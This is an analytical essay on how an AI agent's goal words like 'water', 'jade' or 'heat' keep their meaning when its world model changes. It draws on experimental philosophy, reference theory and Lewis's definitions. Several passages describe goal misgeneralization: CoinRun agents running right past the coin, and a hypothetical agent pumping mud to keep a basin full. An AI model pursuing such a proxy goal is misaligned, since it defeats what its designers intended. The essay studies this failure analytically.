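If the agent's word "water" means whatever its engineers mean by it, then whether the refill protects the water depends on what the engineers mean. Kripke and Putnam expected people to deny that a lookalike with a different chemistry is water, and many later philosophers assumed that nearly everyone shares this judgement. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked people directly and received mixed answers.

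Much of this research concerns psychological essentialism, the hypothesis that people think things have a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are. For water, the obvious candidate is H2O.

### How much H2O a liquid needs

In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt reported four experiments with 159 undergraduates, using everyday liquids rather than lookalikes from another planet. Students estimated the percentage of H2O in liquids that people call "water" and in liquids that people call something else. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that the students put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, so any threshold low enough to count salt water as water would also count tea. Other ratings suggested to Malt that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people consider it water.

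An agent that measured water by counting H2O molecules would therefore depart from ordinary usage, because it would give a lake of tea nearly the same score as a lake of water.

The linguist Barbara Abbott defended the link between the word "water" and H2O. On her account, coffee is water with something added, and people call it "coffee" because that word is more informative. "Water" is also a vague term, which can apply to liquids with different amounts of impurity on different occasions. Her account is plausible for tea, but if people withhold the word "water" from something that is water, their usage is a poor guide to what the word refers to. An agent that learned the word from usage could then learn it wrongly.

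Malt suspected that chemists might answer differently from students. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, ran Italian versions of her experiments on chemists and laypeople. They first had 45 laypeople and 46 chemists each estimate the H2O content of either 47 waters or 47 other liquids. The laypeople's estimates averaged 69% for the waters and 51% for the others, while the chemists' averaged 96% and 68%. In both groups, the estimates for some of the other liquids were higher than those for some of the waters. Chemists, for example, put one water at only 85% and one of the other liquids at 96%.

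Different participants then rated how typical each water was of its category. Typicality correlated strongly with how central the liquid is to human life (0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists). It did not correlate significantly with estimated H2O content in either group, although adding the estimates slightly improved the prediction of the chemists' ratings.

The chemists differed more clearly from laypeople when they judged sentences. They were just as willing to accept that a given water "is a type of water", but more willing to accept that it is "only partly water" or "mostly, but not entirely, water". So chemists seem to have a loose standard that includes river water and a strict one that only H2O meets.

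### Questionnaires about Twin Earth

Tea and river water both contain H2O, so we can learn little from these results about the refill, which contains none. For that we need results on lookalikes such as the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth.

Theorists had proposed two ways in which both appearance and inner nature could matter. Edouard Machery and colleagues had found that both descriptions and causal history affect people's judgements about what proper names refer to, and that the balance varies between cultures. Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept Possession, Experimental Semantics, and Hybrid Theories of Reference*, drew on that work to consider hybrid theories, in which both kinds of information help determine reference. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), argued instead that a natural kind term has a causal-historical reading on some occasions and a descriptive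 reading on others, depending on the conversation. The causal-historical reading corresponds to keeping the referent, and the descriptive one to keeping the role.

Tobia and colleagues tried to tell such theories apart. In their water vignette, astronauts land on a planet that looks just like Earth and drink from its lakes. The liquid tastes like water and quenches their thirst, but a chemical analysis shows that it contains only elemental atoms and no compound molecules. A second vignette describes an asteroid metal that matches a reference sample of gold in every observable property but consists of compound molecules. A third describes striped, 600-pound carnivores in the mountains of Asia that look exactly like tigers but are less closely related to known tigers than lions are.

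The researchers took the wording from an earlier study by Corcoran, who had written the vignettes for another purpose. Corcoran had asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "The liquid is water". The answers formed two separate clusters, so the average, which was near the middle of the scale, described few of the participants.

Tobia and colleagues recruited 600 people online, and each read one vignette. In some versions, the thing described differed from the familiar kind in appearance as well as composition. Participants then chose whether to say that the thing belongs to the kind, that it does not, or that there is a sense in which it does but ultimately also a sense in which it does not truly belong. The results below are for the 391 people who passed both comprehension checks.

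| Vignette | Belongs in one sense but not in another | Belongs | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Only a quarter of those who read about the water lookalike gave the answer philosophers had expected. People probably didn't choose the two-sense answer just because it sounded thoughtful, since most rejected it when the thing looked nothing like the familiar kind (bottom three rows).

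Anyone who counts the astronauts' liquid as water must have in mind a role that the contents of any lake can fill. If the role were "the clear drinkable liquid in *our* lakes", the liquid would not qualify until someone put it in our lakes. The refill puts it there, so people who accept the Twin Earth liquid as water in some sense should also accept the refill as water in that sense.

In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the two-sense statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things with the familiar appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it does not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

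Tobia and colleagues think the best explanation is that people have two separate criteria for a natural kind, one based on appearance and one on inner nature. They acknowledge that people might instead have a single criterion and consider the lookalike a borderline case. Similarly, someone might say that a man who is 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, without having two concepts of tallness. They suggest testing whether people accept such statements about height. The lukewarm ratings in the second experiment do not rule out the single-criterion explanation.

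They also consider whether participants were only speaking loosely, meaning that the liquid could be called "water" without literally being water. They doubt it, because people give the same kind of answer about a mother who looks after her children only to be seen to care. People agree that she is clearly a mother in one sense and not a mother at all in another, and the first sense seems quite literal.

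### The effect of context

If people have two criteria, the situation might determine which one they apply. To test this, Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people one of the lookalike vignettes and then a context. In the scientific context, a university department required that all students be given water for their practical tests. In the legal context, a town prohibited using water for a home pool without approval. People in each story then disagreed about whether the Twin Earth liquid was water. The gold and tiger vignettes had matching stories. Participants were more inclined to count the lookalike as a member of the kind in the legal context than in the scientific one. Participants who received no context gave ratings in between.

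The pattern recurred with a more realistic case, in which a laboratory modifies the genes of salmon so that the fish grow year-round. Both 150 people recruited online and 193 graduate students, most of them from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, were more willing to call the fish salmon when it was for sale at a farmers' market than when it was meant for laboratory tests.

Context explained about 4 to 7% of the variation in ratings across these experiments. People who read the same story in the same context still disagreed a lot. Knowing the context would therefore help an agent only slightly in predicting what a particular engineer would say.

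### Conflicting results

Not all later and parallel surveys support two criteria. *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) describes three experiments in which ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgements also came in degrees, in proportion to how similar a new sample was to the standard ones. This fits one graded criterion better than two separate ones.

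Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues (2023) tested the ambiguity view in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* They gave 600 people online scenarios about newly discovered samples that matched a familiar kind on the surface but differed in deep structure, and they used three different sets of questions. The ambiguity view's predictions failed. The answers were consistent with the traditional view that inner nature is the only criterion for belonging to a kind. Two of the researchers, Jussi Haukioja and Jussi Jylkkä, had also worked on the 2019 paper, so the disagreement is between overlapping teams.

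Part of the explanation may be the wording of the questions. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, ran three studies with 1,723 participants in total. In the third, they kept the scenario the same and found that how they asked the question affected whether people gave essentialist answers. People also answered differently depending on whether a story described the discovery of a new thing or the transformation of a familiar one.

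Their first study covered ten countries and used two scenarios, one about a water lookalike with a different chemical structure and one about lemons that an explosion turns into something like oranges. As Mazzuca and colleagues summarise the results, participants in India and Indonesia gave more essentialist answers than Americans about the lemons, but fewer about the water. So it would be wrong to call one country more essentialist than another in general. People with more education gave more essentialist answers, especially about water.

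That last result matters for the valley because the engineers are highly educated and the people who drink from the lakes may not be. If the agent learns "water" from the engineers alone, it may be closer to the referent policy than the residents would want. However, Tobia and colleagues found no overall difference between their graduate students and online participants in the salmon study, so the effect of education may depend on the case.

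Variation in answers also doesn't prove that people have different concepts. Two people might share a concept but apply it differently because they disagree about the facts, such as how much a difference in composition affects a liquid's behaviour. Cohnitz and Haukioja point out in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* that it is far from clear which kinds of variation would show that people don't share natural kind concepts.

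### From answers to reference, and from reference to values

Some philosophers object to the whole method, arguing that what a word refers to is a different question from what people say about it when they read a story. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, recommend testing how people use a term instead of asking for their intuitions about it. They also criticise vignettes that are fantastical or rely on invented words. Genoveva Martí observes that questionnaires collect people's initial, unconsidered reactions, and asks what philosophers should do with them.

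A defender can reply that initial reactions are evidence of the concepts people have. Jylkkä (2008) argues in his doctoral thesis that intuitions about meaning are a kind of categorisation judgement, that concepts produce these judgements, and that concepts therefore determine reference. On this view, a questionnaire that accurately measures how people sort things also measures what their words refer to.

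Another objection is that ordinary speakers may be wrong. Tobia and colleagues compare "water" with "ribosome", a word whose meaning we would not try to discover by surveying the public. They reply that educated people show the same pattern, citing the graduate students in their study. But about two thirds of those students were in social sciences such as economics, political science and sociology, so they had no more authority on salmon than anyone else. The chemists in Mazzuca's study are a better test for water, and they had a stricter standard available.

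Devitt and Porter's explanation of this difference between chemists and laypeople is that chemists use "water" for a substance with a particular deep structure when they do science, and for anything with the right superficial properties when they talk to laypeople. The word may be ambiguous only for chemists. If so, an agent would have to know who gave it an instruction before it could tell whether the word was ambiguous.

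Even a perfect survey of reference would not show what people value. Tobia and colleagues asked whether the Twin Earth liquid is water, not whether participants would mind having it in their own lakes. Someone could deny that it is truly water and drink it without regret, or call it water in every sense and still object to draining a lake that has been there for thousands of years. Participants also read that the chemical difference "is immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which assumes away the practical question the agent faces.

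The neglect option, in which the H2O is poisoned, shows more plainly that what people call water can differ from what they value. Every item in Tobia and colleagues' vignettes lacked the familiar inner nature, so their experiments don't cover something that keeps its inner nature but loses its useful properties. The Italian studies come closer, since several participants named dirty water when asked for kinds of water, and the researchers' list of waters included muddy water and puddle water. People apparently still call H2O "water" when they would not drink it, but they would hardly conclude that an agent had protected their water by letting it become poisonous.

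For this reason, the engineers would learn more by ranking the possible outcomes than by answering questions about the word. They could say whether they prefer 60 units of clean H2O, 100 units of drinkable XYZ, or 100 units of poisoned H2O, and the agent could understand the answer without a theory of reference. But engineers can only rank the outcomes they think of in advance, so the agent has to rely on the word for the rest.

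### An agent that inherits a mixed pattern

Suppose the agent must choose between those three outcomes based only on the word. It gives the role weight *q* and the referent weight 1 − *q*. The weighted average scores under the two policies are then 60 for the rescue, 100*q* for the refill and 100(1 − *q*) for neglect. The agent chooses the refill if *q* is above 0.6, neglect if *q* is below 0.4, and the rescue in between.

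The surveys support conflicting interpretations of *q*. If "water" has two senses, *q* is the probability that the engineers meant the sense based on appearance and use, and the agent can ask them which they meant. At *q* = 0.5, it expects to score 60 without asking. If it asks, it will choose the refill or neglect depending on the answer and score 100 either way, 40 more than it expects without asking. But if "water" has a single graded sense, *q* is the weight that appearance has within it. The engineers then have no further intention to reveal, so asking which sense they meant gains nothing.

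By the same calculation, taking the answer literally could be dangerous. If the engineers reply "we meant H2O", the agent has a reason to choose neglect. But they may think that water, properly speaking, must have both the right composition and the right properties, which Tobia and colleagues include among the possible views. If the agent counts only liquid that meets both conditions, the rescue scores 60 and the other two options score nothing. The rescue is the only option with the same score on all these readings, so it is a sensible choice for an agent that can't ask or doesn't trust its question.

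If the word does have two senses, context could help the agent choose between them. A water company that asks it to protect the water presumably wants people to have something to drink. Geochemists studying the lakes might give the same instruction and want the original H2O protected. Tobia and colleagues leave open whether context changes what the word means or only which meaning comes to mind. If it only affects what comes to mind, both instructions remain ambiguous, and the agent has a reason to check even when one reading seems obvious.

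A further problem is that the engineers gave their instruction in a practical context, before the agent knew any chemistry, but the agent has to interpret it after running chemical tests. Scientific information of that kind moved human participants towards inner nature. An agent that had picked up the human pattern could therefore switch from the role to the referent because it had learned chemistry, even though the engineers' wishes had not changed. To prevent this, the designers would need to store the instruction's purpose along with its words, so that the agent can interpret "water" in the context in which the engineers used it.

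## Jade and a video-game coin: what a set of samples refers to

The engineers might try to avoid these ambiguities by giving the agent samples of water instead of a description. They could fill some bottles at the lake and tell the agent that "water" covers anything of the same kind as the liquid in the bottles. On causal theories of reference, words for kinds ordinarily get their reference in roughly this way. In Kripke's version, people introduce "gold" by pointing to some items and saying that gold is the substance almost all of them are made of. Later speakers inherit the reference through a chain of uses, as they do with the name "Aristotle", without having to know what gold consists of.

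This looks like a good way to give a goal to an agent that will later change its mind about chemistry. The bottles stay the same whatever the agent believes, so the agent only has to find out what is in them to keep the referent.

### The qua problem

Any sample belongs to many kinds. The sample in the bottles is H2O, a liquid, a compound containing oxygen, something people can drink, and a portion of this lake. Pointing at the bottles doesn't select one of these kinds. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because the engineers must point at the sample *as* something before their pointing fixes a kind.

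Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. The causal theory easily explains why it doesn't refer to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in the history of our word. But every encounter with H2O that led somebody to say "water" was also an encounter with oxygen, so the word traces back to oxygen too.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Kyle Stanford proposed adding negative samples, as when someone points to a panther and says that it is not a lion. The engineers could show the agent a cylinder of oxygen and say "not this". That rules out oxygen, but the agent may still think that "water" means any drinkable liquid. They could add a glass of milk and further samples, but each one helps only with a confusion that the engineers have thought of.

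### Jade

For thousands of years, Chinese craftsmen carved a tough stone called *yu*, which translators call "jade". It was nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Much later they encountered jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium that looks similar. Today "jade" covers both. Putnam wrote in 1975 that the term applies to two minerals although the Chinese recognise no difference between them.

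LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), gives the history a much larger role. As Metapsychology's review of the book explains, the Chinese who met jadeite were in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth. They had applied their word to samples of only one substance, and now they had found a lookalike with a different structure. If Putnam was right about water, they should have refused to call the new stone jade. Instead, after a period of uncertainty and debate, they extended the word to it. When mineralogists established in the 1860s that the two stones differ in composition, speakers had a second chance to restrict the word, but they kept using it for both.

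Speakers included jadeite in "jade", but LaPorte argues that excluding it would also have been a permissible way to refine the word. On his view, usage before speakers encountered jadeite did not determine whether it was jade. Similarly, he thinks "whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists made it true by sharpening the words rather than discovering that it had been true all along.

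A defender of Putnam can reply that "jade" used to refer only to nephrite and that the Chinese changed its reference, perhaps without noticing. On this view, the first person who called a piece of jadeite "jade" was wrong. But that is true only if "the same kind as these samples" already meant the same mineral, and people who knew no mineral chemistry had given little sign of meaning that. The defender must therefore answer the qua problem first.

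Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* points out, but nobody pressed people to change how they used "jade". People once used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, even though sapphires are the same mineral. Sharing a structure was neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a name, so an agent that knew all the mineralogy could not have predicted which stones people would include.

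Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, argues that today's "jade" still behaves like a word for a natural kind, and that LaPorte's appeal to vagueness doesn't explain this. We would not automatically count a third stone with the same appearance as jade, so "jade" is not merely a word for anything that looks right. Longy concludes that there are common natural kinds as well as scientific ones, and that jade is a common one.

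If LaPorte is right, an agent that asks its engineers what they meant may be asking a question that never had an answer. Before encountering jadeite, a jade carver had no view on whether it was jade. The engineers can still decide now, and the agent should probably let them, but they would be making a new decision about the goal.

### What a sortal costs

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny answer the qua problem in their textbook *Language and Reality* with a hybrid theory. A speaker who introduces a term must be in causal contact with a sample, as Kripke requires, and must also think of it under a general category term, or sortal, such as "animal" or "mineral". The causal contact determines which object or stuff is in question, and the sortal determines which of its many kinds the new word covers.

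This changes the rule for keeping the referent. With *S* for the sortal, it becomes:

U(a, w) = the amount in *w* of what is the same *S* as the samples in *a*.

Suppose museum curators teach an agent the word "jade" by showing it 50 nephrite carvings, then tell it to protect the museum's jade. A flood threatens three storerooms, and the agent can save only one. The first holds 60 nephrite carvings, the second 90 jadeite carvings, and the third 120 green glass carvings that visitors can't tell from jade.

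| Sortal | Nephrite room | Jadeite room | Glass room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mineral | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Same gemstone | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Same sort of ornament | 60 | 90 | 120 |

The agent keeps the referent in all three rows, but it saves a different room in each. In the bottom row it does what an agent that keeps the role would do, if the role of jade is to be a handsome green carving. So whether the two policies differ depends on the sortal. When the sortal mentions only how things look or what people use them for, "the same kind as the samples" means little more than "plays the same role as the samples".

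Keeping the referent was originally attractive because the agent didn't need a description that would survive a change of world model. On the hybrid theory, the agent needs at least one descriptive word, the sortal, and that word can turn out not to fit the sample. Aristotle regarded water as an element. If a follower of his had pointed at a lake and introduced "water" as a name for *this element*, the sortal would not have fitted, because water is a compound. On a strict reading of the hybrid theory, "water" would then have referred to nothing. A vaguer sortal such as "stuff" would have fitted, but it would have ruled out far fewer candidate referents.

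This leaves the question of how "mineral" gets its own reference. If people learn it from samples too, the qua problem arises again for that word. At some point a speaker needs a way of grouping things that wasn't learned from samples.

### Whether science supplies the sameness relation

Perhaps the engineers can leave the sortal to science. They could point at the bottles and mean "whatever turns out to be the same substance as this", and chemists would find out what being the same substance involves. Putnam held a view of this kind. McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* (forthcoming in *Synthese*) examines whether such a view can work without Kripke's belief that kinds have essences independent of human interests.

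Putnam came to disagree with Kripke about sameness. Kripke held that one relation of identity applies to tables, people and substances. Putnam held that we ask whether something is the same *table* or the same *collection of atoms*, and that a table with a new leg may be the same table but a different collection of atoms. Avrum Stroll had argued that if water is H2O and ice is H2O, then water is ice. On his view of sameness, Putnam could answer that water and ice are the same substance, which is not absurd.

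Putnam took substance to be the fundamental sortal. Two samples are the same substance if and only if they obey the same natural laws. Scientists found that microscopic structure explains why different substances obey different laws, so having the same composition became the test for being the same substance. Putnam thought this test applied even to speakers who knew no chemistry, since they already intended "water" to cover only what had the same composition as their samples.

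McDowell's first objection is that anyone who found XYZ, the substance in the Twin Earth thought experiment, would lose the grounds for treating composition as decisive. XYZ is supposed to behave like water in every way that people can observe without examining its structure, but the reason for caring about structure was that it explains such behaviour. The philosopher Erik Curiel argues that physicists can derive water's viscosity, specific heats, electrical resistance and much else from its molecular properties, so if another substance matched water in all these respects, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong. McDowell thinks there might then be no fact about whether we should call XYZ water, at least until a successor to modern chemistry came along.

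I don't think this matters much for the valley, because the factory's liquid only has to look and taste like water and keep people alive. It could differ from water in its boiling point or viscosity, and modern chemistry would explain the difference.

McDowell's other objection does apply. He argues that once Putnam has made kinds depend on our interests, he no longer has one relation of being the same substance. Each theory has its own:

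- In Navier–Stokes theory, which describes how fluids flow, any fluid with the same values for the relevant quantities as water counts as water. Ice and steam don't.
- In elementary chemistry, ice and steam are the same substance as liquid water.
- In the Standard Model of particle physics, it seems impossible to pick out water at all.

Water is also hard to define by its chemical structure. Pure liquid water contains ions as well as H2O molecules, and the molecules in ice can have many arrangements. The philosopher Joyce Havstad found that a structural definition of water had to list several alternatives, and that even this definition depended partly on scientists' aims and historical accident.

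So if the refill matched water in viscosity and the other quantities that matter for flow, a flood engineer could correctly call it the same fluid, and a chemist could correctly call it a different compound. The sciences narrow the choice, since none of them groups liquids by how they look at sunset. But an agent told to find "whatever science counts as the same" would still need the valley's engineers to tell it which science to use.

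Someone who shares Kripke's belief in essences can still hope for a unified physics that picks out the real kinds. McDowell calls this a bet on future evidence. If the bet fails, he argues, pointing at samples no longer guarantees that a word keeps its reference when one scientific theory replaces another. That guarantee made samples look useful for an agent whose world model will change.

### The coin at the end of the level

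Engineers teach artificial agents with samples. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some results, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Each reward is a little like pointing, because it marks a situation as good without indicating which feature made it good.

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

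In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agent still avoided hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

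An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so its success rate can mislead. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran past coins it didn't happen to hit.

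The rewards fitted "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" equally well. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it was heading right and not heading for the wall. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how good each situation is, had generalised differently from the same rewards. It gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference.

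Another of their experiments is closer to the jade case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Leaving out the runs where the red line blocked its way, it went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 runs. Its samples had been both yellow and line-shaped, and nothing in training had indicated which property mattered. The Chinese carvers could debate such a question, but the agent's choice was determined by its network structure and training method.

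The agent did much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues added negative samples by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere. A maze agent that had to find cheese needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner where the cheese had been until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

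These were small networks playing simple games, and calling "go right" the agent's *goal* is an interpretation of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following a fixed set of reactions. The test gave sensible results in a tiny grid, but they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

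### Later work on ambiguous training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes levels that tell the intended goal apart from a proxy, such as a level with a moved coin, from levels that don't. The distinguishing levels have little effect if they are rare and training maximises the average reward. Suppose one level in a thousand has a moved coin, and an agent that always runs right scores 1 on the ordinary levels and 0 on the other. Its average is 0.999, so learning to seek the coin would raise it by only 0.001.

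An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score and its own. The agent that runs right has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on the odd one. Minimax regret training is designed to minimize the worst regret, so the odd level dominates the training. To check that failing agents had the wrong goal, the paper measured how well they did at the proxy, which was never part of the training reward. Where their true score fell, their proxy score showed that they were still competent.

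The method needs at least one distinguishing level and a correct reward on that level. A designer who has thought of moving the coin can supply both. But a jade carver could not have included jadeite among the samples before anybody had seen it. Similarly, an agent that adopts a new world model may find distinctions that its designers didn't know they had left unresolved.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, generalizes the problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between goals when different goals fit the training equally well, and shows that training in such an environment may lead to goal misgeneralization. Better knowledge of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that is capable across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that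 environment works, but their result takes the agent's goal as given. An agent could have an excellent model of the level, including the coin, and still be trying to reach the right-hand end.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. The example is clear, but it can only show that the failure happens, not how often it happens in large systems trained mostly on text.

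### Words learned from text

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model such as GPT-3 has learned from many sentences in which people say what sort of thing water or jade is, so it might inherit human sortals along with the words.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, gives some reason to think that language models' words refer. Someone who has read only a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because the name traces back to him. Models learn from text whose words have similar histories, and that may be enough for the models' own words to refer.

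In his reply to them, Ostertag argues that if the history of "water" can't explain why the word means H2O and not oxygen, passing that history on to a model can't explain it either. He considers whether deferring to chemists would help, since chemists don't call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also use the word in its looser everyday sense, and restricting the rule to scientific conversations doesn't work either. As the philosopher Michael Weisberg observed, a chemist who wants water for a warm bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment means something narrower by the word. (Carbon-14 raises a similar question about diamond.) A theory that leaves out speakers' beliefs and intentions also has trouble explaining how the rest of us defer to exactly the right conversations.

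Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, thinks that a language model doesn't need to intend to use a name as others do. Kripke required this intention of speakers to exclude people who deliberately change a name's use, like somebody who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Koch argues that a model doesn't need it because training already makes the model use words as the text uses them. He extends this argument from names to kind terms, including "jade".

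I think Koch's account gives a model human sortals if the rest of the account is correct. He adopts an analysis on which "is water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the liquid in a given sample in the actual world. The people who introduced the word supplied the sortal "liquid", and a later user can borrow the word without being able to state the sortal. This also answers Ostertag's question about oxygen, provided that human intentions count at the start of the chain. The dispute is then only about the last link, from people to the model.

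But a model can't borrow a sortal that the community never had. If a model were trained only on texts from before jadeite reached China, its word for jade would be as unsettled as the carvers' was. Modern text, by contrast, contains the chemist's sortal, the gem dealer's and several others, so a model has to infer from context which one a speaker is using.

Koch's argument is also about what the words in a model's output refer to, and he notes that people could train a system to depart from human usage. Suppose engineers use rewards to further train a language model to protect water in simulated valleys, where the water always collects in the lowest basin. The rewards fit "protect the water" and "keep the lowest basin full" equally well, just as CoinRun's rewards fitted both the coin and the right-hand end. The resulting agent might give a good answer when asked what water is, and still pump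 mud into the basin to keep it full.

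## Heat and caloric: a goal term that nothing fits exactly

The engineers' bottles contain something, whatever it turns out to be. But some goal terms come from a theory, and if the theory is false, the term may apply to nothing. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid, which they called caloric. They believed it flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, pushed a body's particles apart as it entered, and never increased or decreased in total. Physicists later gave up the fluid and identified heat with the disordered motion of molecules. The total amount of heat in this sense can increase, as when someone rubs two cold sticks together.

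Suppose engineers who believed in caloric built an agent to keep a village supplied with heat through the winter. When the agent learns about molecules, it could conclude that heat is molecular motion and go on stoking the fires. It could also conclude that heat does not exist and that its goal no longer gives it anything to do. Both conclusions are consistent with what it has learned about molecules.

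### Defining a term by its theory

The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its special vocabulary, and David Lewis turned the idea into a method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Lewis illustrated the method with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X fired three shots through the French windows, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y and Z, but they can follow because the story gives each one a role. If they find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

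For the caloric theory, the steps are:

1. Write the theory as one sentence: "Heat warms the skin, flows from hot bodies to cold ones, expands bodies, is conserved, and is a fluid." Lewis calls this the postulate. "Heat" is the term to be defined, and the method assumes that we already understand the other words.
2. Replace the term with a variable: "*x* warms the skin, flows from hot bodies to cold ones, expands bodies, is conserved, and is a fluid." Anything that makes this true is a realization of the theory.
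3. Say that there is exactly one such *x*. Ramsey's version says only that there is at least one.
4. Define heat as that *x*.

Theories often introduce several terms at once, and the method defines them together. Let T[τ₁ … τₙ] be the postulate, with τ₁ to τₙ as the new terms. Lewis's 1970 definition of the first term is:

τ₁ = ιy₁ ∃y₂ … yₙ ∀x₁ … xₙ (T[x₁ … xₙ] ≡ (y₁ = x₁ & … & yₙ = xₙ))

The symbol ι means "the thing such that", ∃ means "there are", ∀ means "for all", and ≡ means "if and only if". So τ₁ names the first thing in the only list of *n* things of which the theory is true. The definition isn't circular, because the new terms don't occur on the right-hand side.

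If the theory has no realization, or more than one, Lewis says that its terms name nothing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that when a theory has several realizations, its terms name the members of one of them. Lewis objects that any choice among them would be arbitrary. If the detective's story fits both Plum's trio and another trio, he thinks we should call the story false and say that X is nobody.

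Lewis's definition also covers other possible worlds, which *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* notes should be centred worlds. In each world, the term names whatever uniquely realizes the theory there. The definition therefore keeps the role, and a designer who wants to keep the referent has to add that requirement.

### Near enough

Nothing fits the caloric theory, because nothing both warms the skin as fires do and is a conserved fluid. If the village agent applies the method strictly, it will conclude that "heat" names nothing.

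Lewis thought this too strict. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. His story is then true of nobody, but we would still say that he had found the murderers. Lewis amended the rule so that terms name the members of the nearest realization, provided that there is a single nearest one and it is near enough. He admitted that near-realization is hard to analyse.

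A more precise version requires only that most of the theory's clauses be true. Lewis proposed this for words such as "pain", whose theory consists of commonplace beliefs about the mind. A candidate for a theory with five clauses must satisfy at least three. Molecular motion warms the skin, flows from hot to cold and expands bodies, so it qualifies.

But this method counts each clause equally, and the villagers presumably care more about warm skin than about conservation laws. The table gives each clause a weight, then a second weight for an agent that cares mainly about the fluid. It includes electric charge as a rival candidate because charge is conserved and flows through a wire somewhat like a fluid.

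| Clause | First weights | Second weights | Molecular motion | Electric charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warms the skin | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| Flows from hot to cold | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| Expands bodies | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| Is conserved | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| Is a fluid | 1 | 4 | no | loosely |
| **Score with first weights** | 9 | | 7 | 2 |
| **Score with second weights** | | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose that a candidate needs 6 points out of 9 to count as heat. With the first weights, heat is molecular motion, and the agent keeps the fires burning. With the second, heat is electric charge, and the agent lets the fires go out and collects charge on metal spheres. If the agent refuses to call charge a fluid, charge scores only 2 and heat doesn't exist, although the physics is the same in all three cases.

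The threshold also matters. If a candidate needs 8 points, molecular motion fails even with the first weights. The designer could also make a clause compulsory, for example by requiring heat to be a fluid. Lewis allows for this when he discusses the belief that people are never wrong about being in pain. He says some clauses may be so important that a candidate that violates them cannot be a near-realization.

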